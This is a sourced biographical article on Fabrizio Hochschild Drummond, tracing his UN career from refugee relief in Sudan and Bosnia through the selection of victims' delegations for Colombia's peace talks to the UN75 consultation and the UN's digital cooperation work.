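# Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond: from humanitarian field work to UN digital cooperation

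## Education and field work, 1987 to 2012

Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond is a Chilean-British former United Nations official. He spent his early working life getting food through front lines. Over more than three decades, he worked in refugee relief, human rights and peacekeeping, then at UN headquarters, and finally on digital technology. In January 2021 he became the first UN Envoy on Technology, representing the Secretary-General on digital matters, including artificial intelligence. The UN put him on leave within days over workplace complaints, and his employment there ended in January 2022.

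The UN Secretariat, the organisation's central staff, has four top ranks: the Secretary-General, the Deputy Secretary-General, the Under-Secretaries-General and the Assistant Secretaries-General. Directors, who run divisions, rank below them. Agencies and offices with their own chiefs do much of the UN's work abroad. The refugee agency, UNHCR, protects and assists people who have fled their homes, while UNRWA runs schools, clinics and relief for Palestinian refugees. OCHA coordinates emergency aid among the agencies, OHCHR is the human rights office, and UNDP is the development programme. In each country, a Resident Coordinator leads and coordinates the UN's development agencies. The Security Council sets the mandates of peacekeeping missions, which include both soldiers and civilians. In the years covered here, the Department of Field Support in New York recruited the missions' civilian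 staff.

### Sudan and the occupied territories

Hochschild is an Oxford graduate and speaks English, French, German and Spanish, according to the United Nations' notice of his 2021 appointment, *Secretary-General Appoints Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile as Envoy on Technology*. The notice dates his UN career from 1988, with UNHCR in Sudan. *Fabrizio Hochschild*, a profile from the Institute for Integrated Transitions, a peacebuilding organisation that made him a fellow, says he began in 1987 as a volunteer forester in Darfur, in western Sudan, "and there joined" UNHCR. So he went to Sudan as a volunteer in 1987 and took his first UN job the next year.

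Hochschild (2019) gives the fullest account of his early postings in *So Glad to be Alive*, a podcast interview with UNHCR's communications chief, Melissa Fleming. He recalled Sudan with obvious pleasure. UNHCR issued each field officer an aluminium box containing a tent and expected them to sleep in the refugee camps. He rode a horse to work and kept a pet hyena. Donkeys brought the water, and the only light came from a small solar lantern.

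UNHCR then sent him, at 25 or 26, south to Juba, now the capital of South Sudan, where refugees had attacked the head of office. He learned that the town was under siege when his chartered plane went into a spin above it and the pilot explained that this was to avoid being shot at. Shells hit the town regularly, the refugees who filled it were starving, and everybody expected it to be captured, though the relief convoys kept running. He reported to Khartoum by radio every day in a code that used "dancing" for deaths and "disco" for shelling. When he reported that millions of white butterflies had covered the town one morning, colleagues in Khartoum demanded to know what "butterflies" stood for.

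He moved from Juba to work for UNRWA in the occupied Palestinian territories during the first intifada, the uprising that began in December 1987. He faced tear gas, rubber bullets and sometimes live fire. During a clash in Nablus between stone throwers and Israeli soldiers, a shot hit a young girl in the eye, and he rushed her to hospital. When he drove back into the camp, residents who thought he had abandoned them stoned his car and broke all its windows. None of this frightened him. He came to think that the UN flag protected him and that he was made for such work. He later called this belief a delusion, though perhaps a partly necessary one.

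### Sarajevo and the convoy to Gorazde

He was in Sarajevo before the war. UNHCR had put its main office for disintegrating Yugoslavia there because the city seemed neutral ground between Serbs and Croats. In early 1992 many people still said that centuries of living together would keep the peace. He had made Bosnian friends and gone to the theatre and the cinema with them. Then the roadblocks went up and Serb tanks moved into the streets; a UNHCR vehicle crashed into one of them. In earlier postings he had arrived as a foreigner in a war already under way, and he thought this difference explained why Bosnia affected him and his colleagues so deeply.

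As head of the Sarajevo office, he first tried to keep a supply line open by road from Belgrade, since tanks on the runway had closed the airport. He evacuated three hotels in turn after shellfire set them alight. Hoping for an airlift, he and a colleague, Vesna Vukovic, also looked for places in the centre to hand out food. The duty officer of the UN peacekeeping force, UNPROFOR, offered them an armoured vehicle for the drive along a notorious sniper route, but they took an ordinary car. A Danish observer pressed his flak jacket on them. Each tried to make the other wear it, but neither did, because the people in the streets had none. Hochschild believed that sharing the danger won the townspeople's support and let UNHCR move around Sarajevo as nobody else could. Mark Cutts, who headed the same office for much of the war, wrote a history of the operation for UNHCR's research unit, *The humanitarian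 operation in Bosnia, 1992-95* (1999). It describes how the operation later relied on armoured vehicles and bullet-proof vests to an extent unprecedented in a large relief effort. Even so, the war killed more than fifty aid workers.

By UNHCR's figures, the airlift ran from July 1992 to January 1996, the longest humanitarian airlift in history, and brought some 160,000 tonnes of goods into the city on over 12,000 flights. Soon after it began, Hochschild was eating in the cafeteria of the UN headquarters when shells landed about fifty metres away, among a group of adolescents who came each evening to collect sweets that the soldiers had saved from their rations. He ran out with a stretcher while shells were still falling, and he and the soldiers carried in about half a dozen survivors. After dark the parents arrived, and because UNHCR's people were "the humanitarians", it fell to him and his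 staff to talk to them.

He dates his doubts about the mission to that evening. Governments were presenting relief as the answer to the war in Bosnia, but he began to think the country instead needed an intervention that "silenced the guns". He says the world took four or five years to accept this, and that military force worked in the end.

Hochschild first had to organise a convoy to Gorazde, a mainly Muslim town in eastern Bosnia that Serb forces had cut off. All the aid was going to Sarajevo and none to the east. He negotiated for weeks with Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić, the political and military leaders of the Bosnian Serbs. They kept replying that he could go once they had "cleaned up" there, and he knew what that meant. They eventually agreed. The convoy had about a dozen French soldiers in two armoured personnel carriers, a few military observers, a British army doctor named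 Vanessa Lloyd Davies, a doctor from the World Health Organization and a young Bosnian UNHCR employee, Una Sequeres.

At dusk, Serbs at a checkpoint at the foot of a mountain track warned the party that the way ahead was deadly. They took the warning for a ruse, and in any case had nowhere safe to stop. A little further on they found three Serb soldiers who, in the WHO doctor's judgment, had died within the previous twenty minutes. Then an anti-tank mine threw the leading twelve-tonne personnel carrier into the air, and it landed upside down. Hochschild had told Sequeres to ride in it because it was safer than his own car. The rest of the party crouched in the woods until the firing died down. The soldiers with them wanted to wait another twenty minutes in case it started again, but they waited less than that, though Hochschild could not say how long. Until they opened the carrier, he believed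 he had sent her to her death. Everyone climbed out alive, but Sequeres, the only one without a helmet, had a head wound. A truck then hit a second mine and blocked the track. The party spent the night packed into the remaining carrier, hearing a shell hit Gorazde every minute and expecting one side or the other to come and kill them. In the morning a tank from the Serb base that had fired the shells dragged their truck up the hill, and French troops came from Sarajevo to fetch them.

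*Ambush blocks UN aid convoy in Bosnia* (Barber, 1992), a newspaper report from that weekend dated 26 July, supports the main points of Hochschild's account. It describes the ambush and the rescue from Sarajevo, and reports a "Fabrizio Rothschild", plainly a misprint, as saying that he and his colleagues had not expected to survive. Some details differ. Barber counts twenty troops and describes a sustained attack lasting almost 24 hours, whereas Hochschild remembers two mines and bursts of gunfire. Hochschild's public message in 1992 was also narrower than the lesson he drew in 2019. He told the paper that without a ceasefire the UN could do little for Gorazde's 70,000 people unless it tried dropping supplies from the air. Others were already arguing about force. In the same report, Slovenia's defence minister calls military intervention the only way to stop the war, while the British foreign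 secretary, Douglas Hurd, promises a peace conference that will consider everything except direct Western intervention.

Three weeks later Larry Hollingworth, a former British army officer working for the UN, got through with 50 tons of food and medicine. Schork (1992), in *Siege of Gorazde*, attributed this to ten days of shuttling between the two armies, and to luck. Fighting broke out around the convoy on its way back, and ten Serb soldiers died. Their commander angrily accused Bosnian government forces of preparing their attack behind the convoy. Whether or not he was right, a convoy could become part of the battle even when it delivered its aid.

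Cutts supports the first half of Hochschild's case about aid and intervention. Governments that could not agree on how to end the war concentrated on relief instead, and some officials wanted to keep the aid moving no matter what, because they thought it would contain the crisis and buy time for peace talks. In February 1993, UNHCR's chief, Sadako Ogata, suspended operations until the warring leaders honoured their promises of safe passage, but Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali overturned her decision almost at once. When UNHCR threatened to withdraw that summer, the peace negotiators persuaded it to stay, as one of them, David Owen, later wrote.

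UNHCR also delivered some 950,000 tonnes of relief to about 2.7 million people between 1992 and 1995, and Hochschild himself says that he and his colleagues saved lives without addressing the causes of the war. The second part of his argument, that force is what worked, is harder to settle. NATO bombed Bosnian Serb positions in the late summer of 1995, but the fighting formally ended that December with the negotiated Dayton Peace Agreement, which grew out of a plan that the Bosnian Serbs had at first rejected.

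### After Bosnia

Hochschild went back to work in Sarajevo and found that every shell now frightened him. He was ashamed of his fear, and felt guilty about having risked other people's lives on a convoy that had been his idea. After about a week he left for Zagreb. He tried to return only once, on a military flight that turned back because of shelling at the airport. He took over the UNHCR office in Split, on the Croatian coast, where the agency was preparing a large overland operation into central Bosnia. While briefing diplomats in a Belgrade hotel, a task he had always been good at, he had a panic attack and had to stop. A British military doctor told him that he had post-traumatic stress disorder, which he had never heard of.

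After treatment in Chile, Hochschild was well enough to take a post at UNHCR headquarters in Geneva. He asked for a one-year contract instead of the three years he was due because he doubted he could last. Later he took leave and went back to Chile to farm and write. He searched for water in a dry valley, found none, and returned to UNHCR after about a year and a half. By then he had decided he could stay in the profession only if he could work in war zones again, and he gradually went back to them. His trouble with public speaking lasted some twenty years.

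Few dates are available for his next postings. The UN System Staff College's *Fabrizio Hochschild* lists work with OCHA and in peacekeeping, duty stations in Timor-Leste (East Timor), Serbia, Tanzania, Geneva and New York, and missions to Afghanistan, Albania, Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti and South Sudan. Unusually, the UN itself governed East Timor from 1999 to 2002. The research institute UNU-WIDER judges that this administration blundered early by excluding local people, but then included them and handed over power successfully.

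The record is more reliable from 2005, when he became Chief of Field Operations and Technical Cooperation at OHCHR in Geneva. He held that post until 2009, mostly under High Commissioner Louise Arbour.

### Writing on leadership

Hochschild drew on his field experience in *In and above conflict* (2010), a book-length study available from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. Its starting point is that peacemaking seldom ends when a deal is signed. UN missions and agencies often take the main outside role in consolidating peace, and their success depends on money, united international backing and, most critically, who leads them. Hochschild asked which challenges are particular to UN leaders during and after conflict, and how the effective ones had dealt with them. Arbour, one of the leaders whose views the study records, believed that a leader must first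 make clear what needs doing, and that courage then follows.

Nine years later he more or less reversed that remark. In *Courage and Integrity in UN Leadership*, an essay for the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation, Hochschild argues that clarity of vision and political insight cannot thrive without courage. He means moral courage, the willingness to face condemnation and isolation for a course one thinks right, as distinct from the physical courage to face the fear of death. States get their way through power and resources, but the UN's authority rests on its moral standing, so an official who gives up the principles of the UN Charter under pressure weakens the organisation's only source of influence. The short-term interests of member governments and a slow, risk-averse bureaucracy push officials to do so anyway. On the bureaucracy, he cites Secretary-General Kofi Annan's 2006 reform report, which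 described a "damaged culture" that limited leadership itself.

His model is Dag Hammarskjöld, Secretary-General from 1953 to 1961, who thought integrity meant not only avoiding wrongdoing but also being ready to uphold the UN Charter when doing so was uncomfortable and required sacrifice. On this view, an official who comes into conflict with a powerful state by following the law is acting neutrally. The essay's main example is from October 1960, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded Hammarskjöld's resignation over the Congo crisis. Hammarskjöld answered that he would stay for the sake of the weaker countries, which needed the UN most.

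The case is stirring but does not fit the theory perfectly, because the General Assembly gave him a standing ovation and the theory is about people who stand alone. Hochschild also says little in the essay about how a leader can tell courage from stubbornness. He acknowledges that courage without insight can multiply the obstacles and asks for a mix of the two to suit each situation, but this leaves most of the difficulty unresolved. He does not mention Bosnia, though the Gorazde convoy would have been a hard test. There he had continued despite a warning that turned out to be true, for a cause that nobody could fault, with other people's lives at stake.

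### Field personnel and mental health

From 2010 to 2012 Hochschild was Director of the Field Personnel Division in New York, responsible for the civilian staff of peacekeeping missions. Many of the staff he supported showed severe signs of post-traumatic stress, including survivors of the 2011 attack on the UN compound in Mazar-i-Sharif, in northern Afghanistan, which by his recollection left about eleven people dead. He urged them to speak up and see counsellors, but many peacekeeping staff were on very short contracts and were convinced that admitting to any mental difficulty would count against them at renewal.

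Hochschild had felt the same fear and had told only friends and a few colleagues about his own condition. Years later, as an Assistant Secretary-General, he described it in a video message to all UN staff, and afterwards at length to Fleming. He said he wanted to use his seniority to make it easier for others. Because people in that state tend to hide, he argued, colleagues have to notice and reach out rather than wait for them to come forward, and then get them to professionals. He thought that matters had improved by 2019 but that the stigma was still strong. His own staff had kept quiet because they were on short contracts, which the openness and attention he asked for from colleagues would not change.

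## Colombia, the Central African Republic and the Secretary-General's office, 2013 to 2019

### Three jobs in Bogotá

In 2013 Hochschild returned to the field to lead the UN's work in Colombia, where he held three posts at once until 2016. As Resident Coordinator he chaired the group of UN agency heads in the country and represented them to the government, but he could not give them orders because each answered to a headquarters elsewhere. As Humanitarian Coordinator he led the planning of emergency aid and answered to the UN's relief chief, who runs OCHA. Only the third post, Resident Representative of UNDP, put him in charge of an agency with its own staff and budget, though a country director, Arnaud Peral, handled its daily business. Until a reform in 2019, the UN usually appointed the same person as Resident Coordinator and UNDP Resident Representative.

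Hochschild and a co-author wrote in the UN Chronicle (2020) that the country team had 26 agencies, funds and programmes, with more than 2,300 staff in 24 of Colombia's 32 departments, or provinces.

### The UN's place in the peace talks

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a left-wing guerrilla army, had fought the state for about fifty years, and right-wing paramilitary groups had joined the war against the FARC. Colombia's National Centre for Historical Memory counted 220,000 people killed, 5.7 million driven from their homes and 27,000 kidnapped.

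President Juan Manuel Santos's government and the FARC opened formal talks in October 2012 and held them in Havana. *Designing peace* (Nylander, Sandberg and Tvedt, 2018) describes a process that Colombians ran themselves, without a mediator. Cuba and Norway were guarantors, Venezuela and Chile attended in support, and the UN became involved only in stages. Nylander led Norway's team at the talks.

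The United Nations Chronicle article explains the caution. The government wanted to protect the talks from outside interference, and its relations with the UN had been strained. After earlier negotiations collapsed in 2002, Colombian governments spent years denying that there was an armed conflict, saying the country faced only a terrorist threat. UN agencies kept working with communities in the war zones, and some Colombians thought the agencies were too close to the left. By 2012 the UN was well trusted in civil society but had little credibility with parts of the government.

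The UN became involved in the peace process through public consultation. In 2012 and 2013 it ran regional round tables for the peace commissions of Congress, and the government and the FARC then jointly asked it to organise larger forums with the National University of Colombia. Nylander and colleagues count six of these forums and judge that they connected the talks to public opinion in Colombia, but would have worked better with more local authorities, businesses and grassroots groups. Hochschild's office also supported a national summit in 2013 at which women's organisations demanded to be included in the talks.

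### Choosing sixty victims

On 7 June 2014, shortly before taking up victims' rights, the negotiators asked the UN and the university for three regional forums on the subject and a national one in Cali. The Alcaldía de Cali's *Pnud y Unal darán detalles sobre Foro Nacional de Víctimas* (2014), a notice from the city government, gives the terms of the request. In all, 3,163 people took part, according to Arco Iris' *Las víctimas su incidencia en la Mesa de Negociaciones de La Habana* (2015), a study by the sociologist Jessika Gómez Rodríguez. The state's register then listed about 6.7 million victims.

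The negotiators also wanted to hear some victims in person, and an official body, the national victims' council, was already prepared to send people. Ámbito Jurídico's *Defensoría confirma elección de primeros delegados de la Mesa Nacional de Víctimas*, an article in the legal press, traces the council back to 865 municipal councils and 32 departmental ones. In June the council picked 15 delegates for Havana, according to the news site Colombia Reports in *Colombia selects 15 delegates to represent victims in FARC peace talks* (2014).

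Three weeks later, the Government of Colombia and FARC-EP's *Joint Communiqué* (2014), dated 17 July, instead gave the selection to the UN's Colombia office and the National University's centre for the study of the peace process, which were to consult victims' associations. The two sides invited the Catholic bishops' conference to accompany the work and help ensure that the organisers kept to the criteria of balance, pluralism and fairness. Each delegation had to reflect "the whole universe" of abuses in the conflict and take account of different regions and social groups. A delegation of up to 12 people would attend each round of talks, for at least five rounds. Members had to be direct victims and would speak only for themselves, though the text allowed for cases of collective harm. The negotiators would review the method after every visit.

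In a note from the bishops' conference, reported by the Catholic news agency Agenzia Fides in *The first 12 members of the delegation of the victims will participate* (2014), Hochschild said the organisers had chosen members of the victims' delegation according to who had harmed them, what crime they had suffered and where they came from. A United Nations human rights report also lists ethnicity, gender, age and sexual orientation as criteria.

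The first twelve met the negotiators on 16 August 2014. Five were victims of the FARC, three of the army, three of paramilitaries and one of unknown attackers, according to The Bogotá Post's *Peace Talks*. According to Arco Iris, each person on these visits had 15 minutes, which most used to tell their own story, and the group then drafted a joint statement. Later delegations included some well-known people. In the third group were General Luis Mendieta and Alan Jara, the governor of Meta, who had both spent years as hostages of the FARC, and Aida Avella, president of a left-wing party that had lost thousands of members to assassins. The fourth included the journalist Jineth Bedoya, who had been kidnapped and raped by paramilitaries and later kidnapped by the FARC.

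The fifth and last delegation went in December. At the end of its visit, Carlos Medina, a National University researcher, read out the organisers' totals. Over six months they had selected sixty people, 36 women and 24 men, from 26 departments. *Víctimas piden cese bilateral al fuego en Navidad*, in La Patria, gives these figures. Arco Iris says all 32 departments were represented, but the organisers' own count is probably more reliable. Not all sixty travelled, because one member of the fourth delegation took part from a Colombian prison.

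### Disputes over the selection

Disputes over who could take part began at the forums, before anyone had flown to Havana. Victims of the FARC feared that the organisers would crowd them out. More than a hundred of them, including soldiers and police, arranged to meet in Bogotá on 3 July to demand a guaranteed place, as Contexto Ganadero's *Encuentro de más de 100 víctimas de las FARC* (2014) announced. A week later, about 200 victims of the state and the paramilitaries held their own forum outside the official one in Barrancabermeja, an oil town where paramilitaries had carried out massacres, because they had been left out. More than 400 people attended the official forum, few of them victims of the FARC. In his closing speech Hochschild apologised for "any kind of problem" over participation, according to *Víctimas exigen al Gobierno y las FARC que asuman sus responsabilidades*, a report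 by the news agency EFE carried by El Venezolano Houston.

In another EFE piece, *Las víctimas de las FARC y del Estado divididas*, published in El Venezolano Houston, he said frankly that some victims of the state kept asking for a bilateral ceasefire and a constituent assembly, which were also FARC demands. Victims of the guerrillas wanted to know what had happened to the people the group had kidnapped. In the same article, a UN official insisted that all victims are equal, whoever the perpetrator.

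Bedoya (2014), in *IG asks UN to clarify victim selection process for Colombia peace talks*, reported that a delegate of the Inspector General's Office, the state watchdog over public officials, had written to Todd Howland, a UN official in Colombia. The delegate asked for transparency in selecting victims for the talks and "a just representation for all the victims". Hochschild's August note partly answered this request by setting out the categories of victims, but it did not explain how the organisers chose individuals within each category.

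The Cali forum in early August was rougher. According to Colombia Reports, protesters allegedly harassed victims of the FARC, and someone assaulted a photographer. The Inspector General's Office took credit for getting the FARC's victims their own working table. In its statement, *Miembros de la fuerza pública también son víctimas de las FARC*, the office also took up the difficult question of whether a soldier could be a victim. The army had committed some of the crimes under discussion, but the FARC had held soldiers captive for years and maimed others with mines.

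The organisers settled the matter by balancing the two sides. General Mendieta went in the third delegation. *The 12 new victims taking part in Colombia's peace talks* (Alsema, 2014) links his inclusion to that of Tulio Murillo, a jailed FARC fighter who joined the fourth as a victim of the state. This was even-handed, but it also somewhat confirmed the fear that places were being given out by side. After the first visit, Colombia Reports (2014) had already quoted the government's chief negotiator, Humberto de la Calle, defending the selection as faithful to the agreed criteria of pluralism and balance.

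Other critics objected to the design rather than the shares. Nieto (2014) argued that the Havana talks treated victims as individuals, when whole villages and social groups had suffered collectively. The communiqué's clause on collective harm partly addressed this, and the fourth delegation included the legal representative of a peace community that the army, the paramilitaries and the FARC had all threatened. Arco Iris makes a related complaint that barring people from representing their organisations undercut the movements that had won victims a hearing. Yet each delegate still had to represent a type of crime, a region and a type of perpetrator. The objection has force. The rule kept sixty people from claiming to speak for millions, but the organisers chose them by category and the press introduced them that way, so the public had good reason to treat them as representatives anyway.

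The political scientist Roddy Brett interviewed delegates and others involved in the talks. His *A Participatory Process?* (2025) describes a selection that elite national and international actors designed and led, which is hard to dispute on the communiqué's own terms. The alternative was the victims' council, which had a better claim to speak for registered victims, though it is less clear that its 15 delegates would have satisfied the soldiers' families or the protesters in Barrancabermeja.

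### What the visits changed

Hochschild told Reuters, in a report that NDTV (2014) carried, that he had worked with victims for 30 years and that a workshop with them was among his most moving experiences. He also called the victims' official role in the talks internationally unprecedented. Six years later, in the United Nations Chronicle article, he described the visits as a "game-changer" that had given the war a human face and made ending it more urgent.

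He had helped organise the visits, so his verdict needs support from elsewhere. Nylander and colleagues agree that the visits "transformed the dynamics between the parties", and add that delegates later publicly defended the talks when these were close to breaking down. But Norway too had a stake in the success of the process. Brett (2022), a more independent source, concluded from 68 interviews with participants in the talks that the delegations shaped, within limits, the content of the peace agreement and the relations between victims and perpetrators.

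The dates are less conclusive. Arco Iris notes that the FARC had spoken of "collateral damage" but said on 3 September 2014, soon after the first visit, that it would assume its share of responsibility. But both sides had already listed recognition of responsibility among their principles in June. The last delegation asked for a bilateral truce at Christmas. The FARC declared a ceasefire that month, but it was unilateral, and the FARC had also called Christmas truces in the two previous years. The two sides did not agree on victims' rights until December 2015, twelve months later.

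In *Colombian Victims*, Gomez-Suarez (2014) credited the delegations with winning the talks some legitimacy among sceptics, but warned that politicians who opposed the process were setting victims of the FARC against victims of the state. In November 2014 Hochschild said that groups linked to the paramilitaries were still threatening delegates. "These are not empty words because actions have taken place," he said, as reported by Alsema. The following spring, a lawyers' collective and victims' families listed threats and attacks against all five delegations in an open letter, published in English by Colombia Support Network as *Public communication directed at the discussion table of Habana, the Colombian society* (2015). The list included the killing of Dayan Camilo Liz Potosí, the 17-year-old son of one participant.

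### Ceasefires, language and the later UN mission

The two sides negotiated for years without a bilateral ceasefire, and Hochschild, who had concluded in Bosnia that relief was no substitute for ending a war, argued for one in public and in private. As Humanitarian Coordinator, he could support his case with figures, and in August 2015 he announced that mass displacement had been 27% lower since the talks began than in the 32 months before them. *FARC ceasefires caused decrease in violence in Colombia* (Alsema, 2015) also reports the UN's findings that attacks on civilians were down by 10% but that almost 650,000 people had still lost their homes during the talks. A UN relief official at the same press conference gave particular credit to the FARC's truces, above all the one from December 2014 to May 2015, when recorded violence was at its lowest for years. The timing of that low supports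 the official's claim better than the overall decline does.

In *On the way to peace*, an article from the Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC), Hochschild said that peace with the FARC would be "extremely positive" but that other armed groups would go on harming the poorest communities. In July 2015 he told the press that peace could not last if politicians kept the war going in their rhetoric, and that the guerrillas' talk of a corrupt oligarchy in the hands of imperialism was stigmatising too. *UN urges less aggressive rhetoric as Colombia peace talks progress* (Alsema, 2015) quotes him as adding that a change of tone did not mean "denying that a lot of crimes have been committed". At the government's request, the UN ran a national campaign with much the same aim, called Respira Paz ("Breathe Peace"). By his own account, these efforts failed to unite Colombians behind the talks, and voters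 narrowly rejected the agreement in a referendum in October 2016. The government and the FARC signed a revised text that November.

Jean Arnault led the UN mission that monitored the ceasefire and the FARC's disarmament, which was separate from Hochschild's country team. In August 2015 the Secretary-General sent Arnault, an experienced UN envoy, to the technical talks on ending the fighting. The Security Council created the monitoring operation as a political mission in January 2016. Hochschild's team had been in Colombia for decades and worked on aid, development and local peacebuilding. In February 2016 it set up a fund with the government and donors to pay for early projects in the war zones. Hochschild left the country before the final signing.

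### Two short posts in 2016

He next worked in New York as deputy to the Secretary-General's Special Adviser for the summit on large movements of refugees and migrants. He left before world leaders met for it that September. In July the UN appointed him Deputy Special Representative in MINUSCA, its peacekeeping mission in the Central African Republic, where he spent about half a year as one of the deputies to the mission's civilian chief.

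### Strategic coordination, 2017 to 2019

On 23 December 2016, nine days before taking office as Secretary-General, António Guterres announced Hochschild's appointment as Assistant Secretary-General for Strategic Coordination in his Executive Office at UN headquarters. According to the United Nations' notice, *Mr. Fabrizio Hochschild of Chile* (2017), his task was to help Guterres ensure "coherence" across the UN's political, peacekeeping, development, humanitarian, human rights and rule of law work. He reported to the Chef de Cabinet, who runs the office.

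Each of those fields had its own departments or agencies, and several of their chiefs outranked Hochschild. In Colombia, he had also needed to bring together people he could not command. He had worked in most of the fields himself, which was presumably part of his appeal. In New York, though, he had no agency of his own, and his influence depended on how far Guterres and the Chef de Cabinet backed him.

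According to his IFIT profile, he "established and led system-wide coordination and strategic thinking processes" between 2017 and 2019. The profile doesn't name these processes or give any results, so it shows how he saw the job but little about how well the processes worked. His work on technology also began in these years.

In April 2019, Guterres chose Volker Türk, an Austrian lawyer from UNHCR, to succeed Hochschild, and swore Türk in that July, according to the *Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond* page on the Austrian news site Vindobona.

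## The UN's 75th anniversary and digital cooperation, 2018 to 2020

### An internal strategy and an outside panel

Hochschild came to technology through his coordinating job in the Executive Office. In September 2018 Guterres issued the *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies*, an internal plan covering artificial intelligence, biotechnology, robotics and similar fields. He committed the UN to training its own staff, speaking publicly about benefits and risks, supporting talks on international norms and helping governments build expertise. He also wrote that he might later appoint a technology envoy. Hochschild was then Assistant Secretary-General for Strategic Coordination, and a planning unit under him was to coordinate the work. Guterres credited a small reference group with an integral part in designing the strategy, so Hochschild's confirmed role is in carrying it out.

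On 18 October he presented it to the General Assembly. Governments agreed that technology needed more cooperation, but they had different priorities. According to *UN Member States Call for Technology Governance* (2018), a meeting report from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, Cuba wanted money from developed states, Switzerland wanted innovation-friendly regulation, and Russia, Turkey and India warned of a widening technological divide.

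Two months later, in December 2018, the UN's magazine published Hochschild's article *The Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies*, which gave his own reasons for concern. He argued that policy had kept pace better with atomic energy and spaceflight, which governments developed, than with digital technology. States approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956 and signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967. Private companies now drove the changes, he wrote, and the consequences could surprise even their engineers. He expected AI, machine learning and big data to replace human agency in tasks from driving to warfare and police surveillance. He thought people understood the inventions themselves far better than what they would mean for politics, jobs and human rights. His comparison slightly overstates how well policy kept pace in the past, since the atomic agency's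 statute came eleven years after Hiroshima and the space treaty almost ten years after the first satellite.

In July 2018 Guterres convened the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation to advise on how governments, companies and civil society could work together on digital technology. Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, chaired it. The other 18 members included Vinton Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, the economist Jean Tirole and several government ministers. Hochschild was not a member, and two other officials, Amandeep Singh Gill and Jovan Kurbalija, led the panel's secretariat, according to the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*.

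The Panel submitted its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019. It made five sets of recommendations, on an inclusive digital economy, skills and institutions, human rights, trust and security, and global cooperation. The Panel wanted every adult to have affordable internet access by 2030. It said that people should be able to explain the decisions of AI systems and should remain accountable for those systems. It also called for audits and certification schemes to check AI systems against engineering and ethical standards, and said that nobody should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines.

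### Promotion and the UN75 consultation

On 18 April 2019, while the Panel was still at work, Guterres promoted Hochschild to Under-Secretary-General as Special Adviser on the preparations for the UN's 75th anniversary. According to the United Nations' *Mr. Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile* (2019), he was to organise consultations on the UN's future role, continue advising Guterres on "frontier technologies" and ensure the follow-up to the Panel.

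The anniversary programme, UN75, began in January 2020 with a public consultation about the world people wanted to see in 25 years and what they expected of international cooperation. Anyone could fill in a one-minute online survey, available in 64 languages, or use a UN toolkit to hold a group dialogue and send in a summary. Hochschild's office had planned conversations in classrooms, parliaments, boardrooms and refugee camps. Most of them moved online because of the pandemic, and in April the office added two questions about COVID-19.

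By the end of the year, more than 1.3 million people from all 193 member states had answered the survey. Organisers had registered over 3,500 dialogues in more than 120 countries, but the office received only about 1,200 summaries, from 94 countries. These figures come from *Shaping Our Future Together* (2021), the United Nations' concluding report, which Hochschild's own office produced. The report puts total participation at more than 1.5 million and estimates that over 907 million people saw news of UN75, a measure of publicity rather than opinion.

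The survey respondents were self-selected, and a large number of responses does not correct the resulting bias. People who volunteer for a UN questionnaire probably view the UN more favourably than other people do, and nearly half the world's population was offline. To check the results, the polling firm Edelman Intelligence surveyed representative samples in 36 mainly developing countries, and the Pew Research Center did the same in 14 others. Together they surveyed 50,000 people.

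Self-selection matters most for the finding that 97% of respondents thought international cooperation important for dealing with global challenges. 52% called it essential. Differences between regions also depend on who answered in each place. Overall, 49% of respondents expected people to be better off in 2045 and 32% expected them to be worse off. Optimism was highest in sub-Saharan Africa, at 59%, while 49% of respondents in North America and 48% in Europe were pessimistic. Respondents living in conflict were more hopeful than others. Universal healthcare was the top immediate priority and environmental protection the top long-term one, but 73% of respondents in Latin America and the Caribbean named climate and the environment as a leading threat, compared with 37% in sub-Saharan Africa.

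Participants also asked for a more representative Security Council, fairer hiring at the UN and more accountability. In December 2020, as the consultation was ending, two women who had worked on UN75 filed complaints about Hochschild's conduct, according to *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be*, an article in PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN. He denied any wrongdoing.

Member states negotiated the anniversary declaration separately. Hochschild's office gave them its first findings in April 2020, they reached consensus in July, and the General Assembly adopted the text on 21 September. The declaration contains 12 commitments, including protecting the planet, preventing conflict and improving digital cooperation, and it asked Guterres to recommend within a year how to act on them. The survey had drawn about 300,000 responses by mid-July, and over a million people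 had taken part in the consultation by the day of adoption, as the United Nations' *UN75 Report* (2020) records. Most of the answers therefore came too late to influence the declaration, though they could still inform Guterres's recommendations.

### The case for a "course correction"

In July 2020, Hochschild told Devex, a news site on international development, that only international cooperation could deal with problems such as climate change and inequality, yet governments were retreating from it (Lieberman, 2020, *Q&A*). He said the pandemic had made this contradiction painful, because countries saved lives by working together and lost them through disunity. He did not claim to know whether the world would come out of the pandemic more divided or rebuild cooperation as it had after the Second World War.

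He said many people felt it was time to ask where the world was heading and "what is the course correction?" His answer started with the UN, which still broadly reflected the distribution of power of 75 years earlier. He thought it should reflect today's distribution and give young people, civil society and business a larger voice. He also feared that his contemporaries would be remembered as the "me first, now first" generation, whereas the UN's founders had written concern for future generations into its Charter.

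Hochschild's diagnosis was stronger than his remedy. Changing the Security Council's membership requires amending the Charter, and any of the five permanent members can block an amendment. He acknowledged that reform would take "a huge amount of political will", which a survey can encourage but not create. When his office published the final survey results in January 2021, he suggested that they could inform a "reality check" (Lieberman, 2021, *UN is necessary but still abstract for most people, public surveys show*).

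### From the Panel to the Roadmap

The follow-up to the Panel ran alongside the consultation. UN officials contacted member states and more than 300 organisations about the recommendations, and over 100 sent comments or volunteered to help. Hochschild's office then coordinated eight online round tables on different groups of recommendations, each led by a few "champions". His office was a champion in three of them, covering AI, digital trust and security, and the institutions for digital cooperation. In the AI group it worked with Finland, France, UNESCO, the UN's data initiative Global Pulse and the non-profit Future of Life Institute. OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft, Tsinghua University and the governments of Ghana, Brazil and Singapore also took part.

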